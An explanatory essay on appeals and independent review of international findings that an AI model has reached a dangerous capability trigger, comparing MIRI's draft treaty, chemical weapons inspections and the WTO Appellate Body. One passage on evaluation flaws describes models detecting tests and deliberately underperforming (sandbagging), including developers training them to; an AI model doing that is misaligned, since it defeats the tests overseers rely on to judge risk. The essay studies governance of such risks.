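# Appeals and independent review of contested international AI capability findings

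## What a capability finding is and how it can be wrong

A capability finding is an official decision about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Under some proposed treaties, a developer would have to stop training a model if an international body found that it had reached a dangerous level of ability. A developer that thought the finding was mistaken would want to contest it, and its government might too. No treaty of this kind is in force and nobody has brought such a challenge, so lawyers who want to know how one might go have to reason from trade disputes, sanctions lists, anti-doping cases, investment arbitration and arms control.

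Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. They do not write its abilities into it line by line, so they have to test it to learn what it can do. This is why capability findings are necessary and why test results are the main evidence in any dispute, although testing methods are still immature.

### From a trigger to a halt

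States first write a *capability trigger* into a treaty, which is a level of AI ability that brings a restriction into force once an authority finds that a model has reached it. Testers then run a *capability evaluation*, in which they set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how many it completes. Based on the result, the authority may make a *trigger finding*, a formal decision that the model has reached the trigger. The developer must then suspend training, which is called a *halt*. If the authority decides that the model has not reached the trigger, or refuses to make a trigger finding, the outcome is a *negative finding*.

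*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and offers its own. Under that plan, only models trained with more than a set amount of compute would be tested. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Exceeding the threshold would trigger testing but would not show that a model is dangerous. Thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

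AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, would set the threshold and revise it. They would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the model posed no unacceptable risk, whether through loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use. If the institutes decided that it posed such a risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused.

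A decision about "unacceptable risk" depends on more than a test score. The institutes could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level, and people can disagree about an argument in more ways than about a pass mark. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because of the access and security clearances these require, so the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. The Chinese government would then rely on American testers for its knowledge of American models, and the US government would rely on Chinese testers for its knowledge of Chinese models.

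Each state would bear the final responsibility for enforcing the pause. None of the listed provisions lets the developer or its state contest the institutes' decision. That gap matters more if nobody can force a state to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) pessimistically assumes that the parties cannot shut down one another's training, and that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, a government that believes a finding is wrong and has nowhere to appeal can ignore the finding or leave the treaty.

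### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty gives any body the power to make a trigger finding or order a halt. Apart from domestic law, such as the EU's AI Act and the bills before the US Congress, the nearest equivalents are the developers' own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that ties decisions on release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, with model tests as part of the evidence, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Outside testers take part by invitation, and Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, says several companies have voluntarily given them access before release.

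A company can also pause its own AI training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported one such decision at the start of September. The decision did not require a finding by anyone else, and there was no question of appeal because the company could lift the pause itself.

The industry's calls for something broader have so far been requests and statements of intent. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the request more modestly, as asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories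 endorsed a slower pace of development. The endorsement is not binding, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) treated it as a turning point. Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Trump as obstacles. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that policymakers elsewhere gave the idea a mixed reception.

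International lawyers responded within the week to the warnings from company leaders. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), published in the online journal Just Security, argued that the warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), in the same journal, argued that states can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Such an audit provides the evidence for a capability finding, but does not by itself give a remedy to a developer that disputes it. The developer would need to be able to appeal to someone other than the auditor.

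The discussions between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 have not produced a body with power over training. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, now less than a month away. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

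There is also a plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, describes as a treaty-based body that would set safety standards and monitor compliance. The post examines the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. The agency's statute took many years to conclude, and its members' differing interests often lead to deadlock. The post therefore recommends a general convention first and detailed protocols afterwards. Rules on triggers and appeals would presumably be left to the protocols, so an organisation could exist for some time before anyone had settled how to contest its decisions.

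### A case to argue about

There is no real finding to study, so this example is invented. Suppose a treaty triggers a halt when a model passes half of an agreed set of tasks. An international laboratory gives a model 200 tasks, and the model passes 112 of them, or 56 per cent. The authority makes a trigger finding and the halt begins. The developer and its home state object.

The threshold is 100 passes, and the model scored 112. If the developer showed that thirteen of those passes should not have counted, the score would drop to 99, which would no longer support the finding.

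### How the finding could be wrong

The developer can object to the choice of tasks. The 200 tasks stand in for everything a user might do with the model, and they may be too few or too unlike real use. Chance affects the score more in a small sample, and another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Adding more tasks does not help if they are also unlike real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but attackers' problems do not come from a question set, and the model may show much more ability in real conditions than it did in the test.

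A finding also depends on how much effort the testers put into drawing the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. They can reword the instructions, supply tools, allow many attempts or give the model some extra training. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompts alone can shift the results significantly. Too little effort produces a score below what the model can do, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats a test result as a lower bound on ability.

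Because the finding is a lower bound, the developer in the invented case will have difficulty contesting it. The model has passed 112 tasks, and complaining that the testing was weak will not reduce that number. The developer has to argue that some of the passes should not count because the testers gave hints, let the model try a task hundreds of times and counted a single success, or trained it on near-copies of the questions. Whether hundreds of attempts are excessive depends on what the states wanted to know when they set the trigger, since a well-funded criminal group would also try hundreds of times. Some developers say that they can elicit better performance from their own models than outsiders can, and they may well be right, but a developer facing a halt also has the most reason to keep the score low.

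An advanced model may also score below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills because it detects that it is being tested. IAPS calls the ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*, and researchers call the underperformance sandbagging. A developer could also train a model to sandbag. Finke, who studies the conditions under which states might loosen a limit on AI, expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying such a condition whatever its purpose. Sandbagging doesn't help the developer whose model scored 112, since it could only mean that the true figure is higher. It matters for a model that scores 95, because the authority makes a negative finding and training continues. The developer has no reason to complain, so a challenge would have to come from someone else.

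A capability finding can also become outdated. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a given system, and a model in training keeps changing. By the time anyone hears an appeal, the latest version may differ from the one the laboratory tested. More training usually makes a model more capable, so the old score may understate the danger, but it may overstate it if the developer has since removed the capability that caused concern.

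Even a flawless test may produce a finding against a harmless model if the states defined the trigger badly. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology and still be of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with the model's help.

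Finke observes, though, that the conditions for ending a limit that best track the real risk tend to be the hardest to establish beyond dispute. The same should hold for conditions that impose a limit. A trigger such as "half of the task set" is easy to check but crude. "Unacceptable risk" is closer to what everyone cares about, but two honest experts can apply it to the same model and disagree. Reviewers who must apply the treaty as it stands cannot fix a bad trigger of either kind, and only the states can do so by amending the treaty.

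A developer can also complain that the authority breached procedure, for example by testing the wrong version, skipping a repeat run that its own rules required, or withholding the evidence. The breach does not show that the score is wrong, but it removes a reason to trust it. Recent US cases give some idea of how this affects developers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June 2026 the US government in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". These cases involve only one government, which restricted release without halting training. Still, a company judged on unspecified criteria cannot show that its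 model falls below the threshold, because it does not know what the threshold is.

A home state is most likely to charge that a finding was politically motivated. Finke estimates that US models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt of that length could erase the lead if it applied only to the United States, so a rival with influence over the authority would be tempted to seek one. Finke also expects some actors to devote resources to keeping a limit in place after safe development has become possible. But a government and a council of experts may also disagree in good faith, because they weigh mass unemployment differently against the danger of AI systems that escape control, or because one is more cautious than the other. Motive is hard to prove, and a finding made from a bad motive can still be correct.

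The effect of these errors depends greatly on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show a model to be dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would require the developer to produce "affirmative evidence of safety", though they admit that nobody can yet provide its ideal form, an account of how a system reaches its conclusions. An unclear test result lets training continue under the first rule but stops it under the second, so more of the second rule's mistakes will be unnecessary halts. Better testing would reduce the problem but not remove it. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" function, so a negative finding does not guarantee safety.

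### What any review has to settle

The *review body* hears challenges, and the states that create it have to make several choices before the first case arrives. One is who has *standing*, the right to bring a challenge. Treaties bind states, so their drafters might let only states complain, but the developer loses the training run. The developer and its government may want different things. A government could drop a good objection in exchange for a trade concession, and a developer could press a bad one that embarrasses its government. If only the developer and its government have standing, nobody will contest the negative finding on the model that scored 95.

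The *standard of review* is the rule on how far the review body may replace the first decision-maker's judgment with its own. Review can range from deciding the whole matter afresh to asking only whether the decision was reasonable. In the invented case, a fresh decision could involve a *retest*, a repeat of the evaluation by the same laboratory or another. A narrower review might examine the thirteen passes that the developer disputes. An even narrower one would check that the laboratory followed its own rules, without reconsidering the score.

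If an appeal has *suspensive effect*, a halt on training does not apply until the review body rules, so a developer could file a weak appeal and finish the training run first. Without suspensive effect, a developer with a good case loses months to a mistake. Other fields usually compromise through *interim relief*, a temporary order that suspends the contested measure or keeps it in place until the final ruling.

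The ruling may bind the authority or only advise it. A body with binding powers might cancel the finding, send it back for reconsideration, or replace it with its own. Replacing the finding gives the body the most control over the outcome, and states may resist that. Finke thinks governments would see relying on an expert council's judgment of AI risk as a limit on their sovereignty, and would be less willing to join an agreement that included it.

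The remaining choice is who sits on the review body, and different errors call for different reviewers. A second laboratory can check whether 112 passes would hold up in a repeat test, but it has no particular skill in judging whether a rival state pressured the authority. Judges are used to questions of procedure and bias but would need help with a dispute about prompts. Diplomats can weigh whether a halt is worth a crisis between two powers, but a losing party would suspect their motives first. The candidates for the last word therefore include a political council, a standing tribunal, arbitration among willing states, an ombudsperson who can only recommend, and specialists who would repeat the test before arbitrators ruled on any remaining issues.

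## A political council should have the last word

A council of governments should make the final ruling on a disputed halt, mainly because governments would have to enforce it. A halt holds only if states are ready to cut off a company's chips, impose sanctions or go further, and judges can do none of these things. Arms control already works this way. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer the worst cases to the United Nations. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that they cannot order the use of force, which only the UN Security Council can do. Ralf Trapp is a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty.

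Governments also tend to keep judges away from security questions. Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states, only if both sides agree. The OPCW can ask the court for an advisory opinion, but only with the General Assembly's permission. The article does not affect the procedures for dealing with violations, so, as Trapp notes, nobody can use a lawsuit to get around them. The United States has clashed even with the appeals judges of the World Trade Organization, whose cases mostly concern tariffs and subsidies. It would be unlikely to let judges decide whether a rival may keep training its most powerful AI model.

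The same reluctance can extend to councils. The nuclear test-ban treaty provides for a council, but nothing in the treaty empowers it to impose a solution on the parties to a dispute, according to FAS's *Article VI*, a commentary on the treaty. States that want a council to have the last word on AI would have to give it more power than the test-ban treaty gives its council.

A council can also act faster than a court. Its members can vote within a day if they want to, whereas a court has to receive written arguments and hear both sides. This speed matters a lot to people who fear that a model could escape human control while a case is being argued.

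### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty built around such a council. MIRI is a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is in the paper by Scher and colleagues. The drafters say on the website that they are not well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

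The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a technical secretariat under a Director-General and an Executive Council of states above it. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires the agency's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they limited compute instead.

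Once an approved run is under way, the agency can pause it, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency deems it safe to continue. The same order both finds that the trigger has been met and halts the work. No score or list of tasks defines "worrisome".

Article IV allows appeals only against excessive delay, not against pause orders. If the agency does not respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend its review any number of times. A state may then complain of excessive delay to the Director-General or the council.

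Emergency changes to the rules have a stricter limit. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately lower the compute thresholds, reduce the maximum size of chip clusters exempt from monitoring, or widen the ban on certain research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Council members try for consensus, but if they haven't reached it after 24 hours, they decide by a majority vote of those present. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 24-hour rule for its full conference of members, but requires a two-thirds vote.

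The two clauses are inconsistent. If the Director-General cuts the compute limit to a tenth of its current level, every larger run stops, and the council must back the cut within 30 days or let it lapse. If the Director-General instead pauses a single company's run, the council never has to vote. Applying the 30-day limit to pause orders would fix this, but if the council then failed to reach a majority, the pause would lapse even if the agency still considered the model dangerous.

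Under Article XI, a state concerned about how the treaty is working notifies the state responsible, the Director-General and the council. The state responsible must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the council can take up the matter, ask the secretariat for documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

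Article XII defines these actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware. A state may take them as a last resort, without asking the council first, if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The council reviews each action afterwards. If it decides that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use its Article XI powers against the state responsible, but the action may already have destroyed a data centre.

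The threat of such strikes explains the short deadlines. Scher and colleagues set them in hours and days in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they act, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also expect AI that does its own research to reach superhuman levels in "months or a few years". If so, a ruling in three weeks would usually be soon enough to keep up with the technology, but a nervous rival government may not wait that long. The deadlines also bind only the state that has to answer the complaint. Article XI sets no deadline for the council's ruling, which is what the rival would be waiting for.

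### Fifteen states or two

The two versions differ most in who sits on the council and how it votes.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Body that orders a pause | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Council | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected for two years | The United States and China at first; others may join |
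| Voting | Majority, no vetoes | Consensus; each member can veto the technical body's decisions |
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | By the agency, with an appeal against excessive delay | By American and Chinese inspectors on site, in writing, with no appeal against delay |
| Emergency changes | Lapse after 30 days without council approval | The same, and either member can veto them |
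| Reply to a complaint | 36 hours, then 5 days | The same |
| International Court of Justice | In the notes only | In the notes only |

The veto would let the United States, on the council of two, cancel a pause order against an American company by itself. To win a challenge on the website's council, it would need seven other votes, assuming that everyone attends.

The drafters mention the court in only one sentence, in their note on *Article XI*, which appears in both versions. They write that parties to the chemical weapons treaty are "encouraged" to refer cases to the court "as appropriate", though the treaty itself requires mutual consent. The drafters left the court out of their operative clauses, so a state that loses before the council cannot appeal to a judge.

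### The chemical weapons precedent

MIRI's drafters took most of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cut its ten-day deadline for explanations to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. The council has 41 members, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, so 31 must agree, even if both states hold seats and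 only 39 members can vote.

The council may keep considering the case, but this must not delay the inspectors. After the inspection, the council reviews their report and decides whether anyone broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right. It can consider making an abusive accuser pay. Both the accuser and the accused may take part in the review.

MIRI cites this as its model for inspections, but its council votes to approve an inspection, not to block one. Under the convention, an inspection would go ahead even if 30 of 41 governments objected. The version on MIRI's website requires a majority of the council to approve each inspection. The paper's version requires both members of a two-member council to approve, so China alone could keep inspectors out of a Chinese data centre.

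The convention's rule would suit a disputed halt better. The agency's order would stand unless three-quarters of the council, or 12 members out of 15, found within 12 hours that it was abusive or outside the treaty. A fuller review would follow. The council could quickly overturn absurd orders without its diplomats having to assess a technical test overnight. A developer with a reasonable but complicated objection would still have to keep its training stopped while it waited for the fuller review.

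Nobody knows whether the council could decide in 12 hours, because by 2021 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2021) records that its staff must still be ready for one. The best-known chance to use the procedure came in April 2018, when the United States led missile strikes on Syria's chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) includes a question from Paul Walker, an arms-control specialist at Green Cross International, who asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew the sites well enough to bomb them. One episode proves little, and the Syrian government was not very cooperative. Still, the episode counts against MIRI's hope that a fast procedure will persuade states to refrain from attacking,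 because the United States and its allies attacked even though the convention offered a procedure measured in hours.

The council's record on violations is better, though slow. Trapp says the negotiators saw judging violations as a political process centred on the council, with inspectors supplying the facts. They had the council decide by vote because seeking consensus could have blocked urgent decisions. In his account, the system worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in Syria. Those attacks and the chemical weapons attack in the English city of Salisbury split the members.

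Syria lost its voting rights in 2021, three years after the missile strikes. It was the first member to receive this penalty, and it regained its vote in July 2026, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By then President Assad had fallen and the new government had opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors. The council spoke of a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A developer that had removed a dangerous ability from its model would want a council to take that change into account in the same way, but in much less than five years.

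### A judge in its own case

The obvious objection is that the council would be judging itself. Under the website's plan, it would appoint the Director-General, oversee the secretariat and approve its recommendations, then hear complaints about the secretariat's actions.

The council's permanent members would also be judging their rivals. A halt only on American training could end the United States' lead, so a Chinese vote to uphold the halt and an American vote to lift it would both look self-interested.

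Excluding the states concerned, as the convention does for its 12-hour vote, would help a council of 15, but it would not work in a council of two because removing the accused state would leave its rival to decide alone.

Elections do not solve the problem either. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW's council for the fourth time running, with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that a bloc with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, as Telyashev (2026) reported for Russian state media in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. A bloc that size can stop a council that needs a two-thirds majority to act. MIRI's proposed permanent seats would avoid that dispute,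 since no great power could lose its place, but they would also guarantee seats to the states most likely to be accused.

The best reply is that council members do not have to be neutral as long as the same rule can be used against them. If Washington helps to uphold a flimsy finding against a Chinese model, it gives Beijing a precedent to use against the next American one. A tribunal would also be subject to politics, because it would depend on the same governments to carry out its rulings. And expertise cannot settle some of the disputes, such as how much risk justifies stopping a project worth billions. Governments regularly make that kind of judgment for their citizens.

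I find this argument persuasive about risk but much less so about test results. Whether a tester gave the model a hint is a matter of fact, and diplomats have no special way of finding out. Fear of precedent would also influence only states with advanced models of their own, which most of the ten elected members would probably not have. They could vote for or against any halt without worrying that they would be next.

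### The 112 passes before the council

Suppose the developer in the invented case of the model that passed 112 of 200 tasks is American, and the states have written the 50 per cent trigger into an annex. Without that annex, the agency could be as worried by a score of 99 as by one of 112, and there would be no point in arguing over thirteen passes.

Under the website's rules, the agency pauses the run. Only states can complain, so Washington does it instead of the developer. Article XI assumes that the complaint is against another state, but this one is against the agency, so strictly nobody has to reply within 36 hours or five days. Even if the agency replies, Washington still needs the test records. Under Article XIII, the agency may tell governments which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results, but a summary might not show which 112 tasks the model passed, let alone how.

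If the records do come out, the council can hold a closed technical session on the thirteen passes, using papers prepared by the secretariat whose finding is contested. If it reaches no consensus within 24 hours, it votes, and Washington has one of the eight votes it needs. The vote could come about six days after the complaint if everyone hurried, though no clause requires them to. Even if the thirteen passes are discounted and the score drops to 99, the pause lasts until the agency deems the run safe, and no clause expressly lets the council lift it. The council's surest recourse is to dismiss the Director-General, which takes two-thirds of the votes, or ten if all 15 members take part.

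Under the rules in Scher and colleagues' paper, a French developer would need its government to persuade the United States or China to veto the pause. If the developer were American, the United States could veto the pause on the first day, whether the score was 112 or 99. China could complain to the council, but the council could do nothing without American consent. China would then have to decide for itself whether the evidence justified protective action.

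## A standing appeals tribunal should have the last word

The judges of a permanent tribunal would serve fixed terms and hear every case. The main argument for such a tribunal is that, unlike a state with a veto, it would have to treat a score of 112 differently from a score of 99 and give its reasons.

Suppose the tribunal rules in its first case that a task solved once in 300 attempts counts as a pass. Every laboratory and developer would then know the rule, and the judges would have to explain any departure from it in a later case. A council could count such passes against a Chinese model in March and ignore them for an American one in June without giving a reason. Weaker states would gain the most. France, for example, could bring its own case for a French developer instead of asking Washington or Beijing for a veto. Written reasons would also help the losing government explain to its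 own company and legislature why it is complying. A finding that hints given to the model made no difference is easier to defend at home than an eight-to-seven vote.

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best test of these claims. It heard appeals in trade disputes from the organisation's founding in 1995 until 2019, when one member's refusal to fill its seats shut it down. The comparison is close on procedure, because governments agreed in advance to accept rulings about their own industries. It is weaker on the stakes, since a mistaken order to resume training might do far more harm than the financial losses caused by a mistaken tariff ruling.

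### How the Appellate Body worked

A WTO dispute starts before a panel of experts chosen for that case, who hear both governments and write a report. Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, a report became binding only if every member agreed, including the loser, and from the early 1980s losers increasingly refused. The WTO's founders replaced this rule with *reverse consensus*, under which a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

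Because reports would now take effect almost automatically, governments wanted protection against bad ones. They created a standing body of seven people with four-year terms, as the WTO's *Appellate Body* describes. Three of them heard each appeal and discussed it with the other four. They could uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal conclusions, and their own report also took effect by reverse consensus. Article 17 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs the procedure (published on EUR-Lex), limits appeals to questions of law, so the panel's findings of fact normally stood.

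The founders required ordinary consensus, rather than reverse consensus, to appoint judges. Every member government has a seat on the Dispute Settlement Body, which made the appointments, so a government that could not block a ruling against it could still block the next judge's appointment.

The WTO's Appellate Body issued 168 reports from 1996 to the first half of 2020, or about seven a year (WTO, 2020). Members took more than 600 bilateral disputes to the WTO system in that period, while the International Court of Justice had dealt with 178 disputes since 1947. Members appealed 68 per cent of panel reports on average, and 87 per cent in 2014, according to tralac's *Appellate Body issues annual report for 2014*. The first ruling was therefore usually not the last. An AI tribunal would probably hear far fewer cases, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and so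 would build up a body of rulings much more slowly.

There is good evidence that a standing appeals tribunal keeps rulings consistent. *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, examines every panel ruling since the WTO's Appellate Body stopped work and finds that panels still follow its earlier decisions. Losing governments also seem, on the whole, to have accepted the Appellate Body. China and the European Union have both lost cases there and still call for its return.

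Equality between strong and weak states is harder to show. Any member could win a ruling against the United States, but that did not guarantee a change in American law. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled largely for Japan in a dispute over duties on hot-rolled steel. Washington corrected its duty calculations but left other parts of the ruling to Congress. It was still filing progress reports in April 2026, the latest being addendum 269, according to the US trade representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). An AI tribunal could expect similar trouble if a halt needed new domestic legislation, so states would have to pass the laws that enforce a halt before the first case.

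### How one member stopped it

The United States began blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016, under President Obama, and continued under President Trump. In August 2018 it refused a second term to Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing, which left three judges, the fewest who can hear an appeal (Raja 2018, *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*). The body lost that quorum on 11 December 2019 (Hart and Murrill 2021, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). All seven seats are now empty.

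Governments can still appeal, however. Once a government files an appeal, the other members cannot adopt the panel report until the appeal ends, which cannot happen without judges. Trade lawyers call this an *appeal into the void*. It leaves the panel's ruling without legal force, so the losing government regains the veto that reverse consensus was meant to remove.

China's WTO complaint about American tax credits for clean energy shows what happens when no working tribunal can hear an appeal. China opened the dispute in March 2024, and South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) lists 24 other members that reserved the right to take part. The panel's report came out on 30 January 2026. The United States appealed, and the chair took the report off the agenda for the February meeting, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).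 At that meeting the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges for the 95th time, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Because the Appellate Body could not hear the appeal, the panel's ruling was not binding.

Other governments also appeal into the void. Indonesia did so after losing to the European Union over Indonesia's limits on nickel exports, and the EU was still objecting to the tactic in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022.

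Sometimes the possibility of such an appeal is enough to stall a ruling. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan against India's tariffs on technology goods, and by April 2026 the two sides had postponed the vote on adopting the report nine times. If either asks for a vote, the report will be adopted unless all members agree to reject it or one of the two sides appeals first. Taiwan therefore cannot press for adoption without giving India a reason to block the ruling by appealing.

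The EU, Brazil and Britain have rules that let them retaliate against a government that appeals into the void, according to Kaushik and Mann's *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System*, a 2026 paper from an Indian research institute. Other WTO members have agreed in pairs not to appeal, or have joined an interim arrangement that replaces the appeal with arbitration.

### The American complaints

The United States argues that the judges made law. In its April 2026 statement it said that dispute settlement was never meant to create rules that would "add to or diminish the rights and obligations" of members, which Article 3.2 of the Understanding forbids. It presents this as a sovereignty issue, since Americans would be subject to rules Congress had not approved. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) adds that the system adopts readings that depart from the agreed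 text and then in effect treats them as precedent.

Washington has also complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, decided points they did not need to, and reinterpreted members' domestic laws, whose meaning it regards as a question of fact for the panel. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019. If each came from a different report, they would cover a third of the body's reports. The American delegation called the breaches systemic.

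The members who want the body back reply mainly with procedural arguments. Colombia, speaking for them, says that the Understanding obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise and that reform talks are no reason to stop the appeals. The EU argues in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that since December 2019 no member has had a guarantee of binding, independent rulings with a right of appeal. There was also an offer on substance in 2019, when David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision meant to meet the American concerns, but the United States rejected it.

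The complaints have some basis. Kaushik and Mann credit the judges with keeping to the normal rules for interpreting treaties, but note that the Understanding lets adjudicators "clarify" the rules without settling how far they may go in filling gaps. *MC14*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many other members were unhappy with the body's performance, though not always for the same reasons.

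The complaint about precedent is awkward for supporters of an AI tribunal because precedent provides the consistency that makes a tribunal attractive. Developers can rely on the ruling that one success in 300 counts as a pass only if later judges must follow it, but in that case the judges have in effect added a line to the treaty. States could keep the precedent and reserve the power to correct it. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation of their rules by a three-quarters vote, but they prefer consensus and have not used this power. An AI treaty could make such votes routine and apply the results only to later cases, so that governments could change a rule without rescuing a developer that had already lost.

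### Where things stood in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, put forward for the 102nd time the proposal to start filling the seats. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In June the United States had said the proposal would restore a body "with all of its fundamental problems", Third World Network reported.

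WTO members have begun to discuss a smaller reform, and an information session on 27 October dealt partly with making panel reports final. A panel's ruling would then take effect by reverse consensus with no appeal. This would end appeals into the void, but nobody could correct a panel that had misread the law. Members would probably need consensus to change the Understanding, so one objection could stop this reform too.

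There is little sign of quick agreement. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, the Brazilian ambassador who now chairs the Dispute Settlement Body, said in May that he intended to restart the reform talks (Kanth, 2026, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*). In September Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. Governments still have not given up on panels, and at the November meeting Brazil asked for one to examine new American duties on its goods.

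### Judges whom one state cannot block

The 132 members are almost four-fifths of the WTO's 166, so either a two-thirds or a three-quarters vote would have filled the seats. An AI treaty could require its members to seek consensus on a new judge for 60 days and then vote. It could also keep judges in office until their successors arrive, to prevent the bench from emptying. But a government that liked a particular judge could then block the successor and keep the judge for years, so this rule works better alongside a vote than in place of one.

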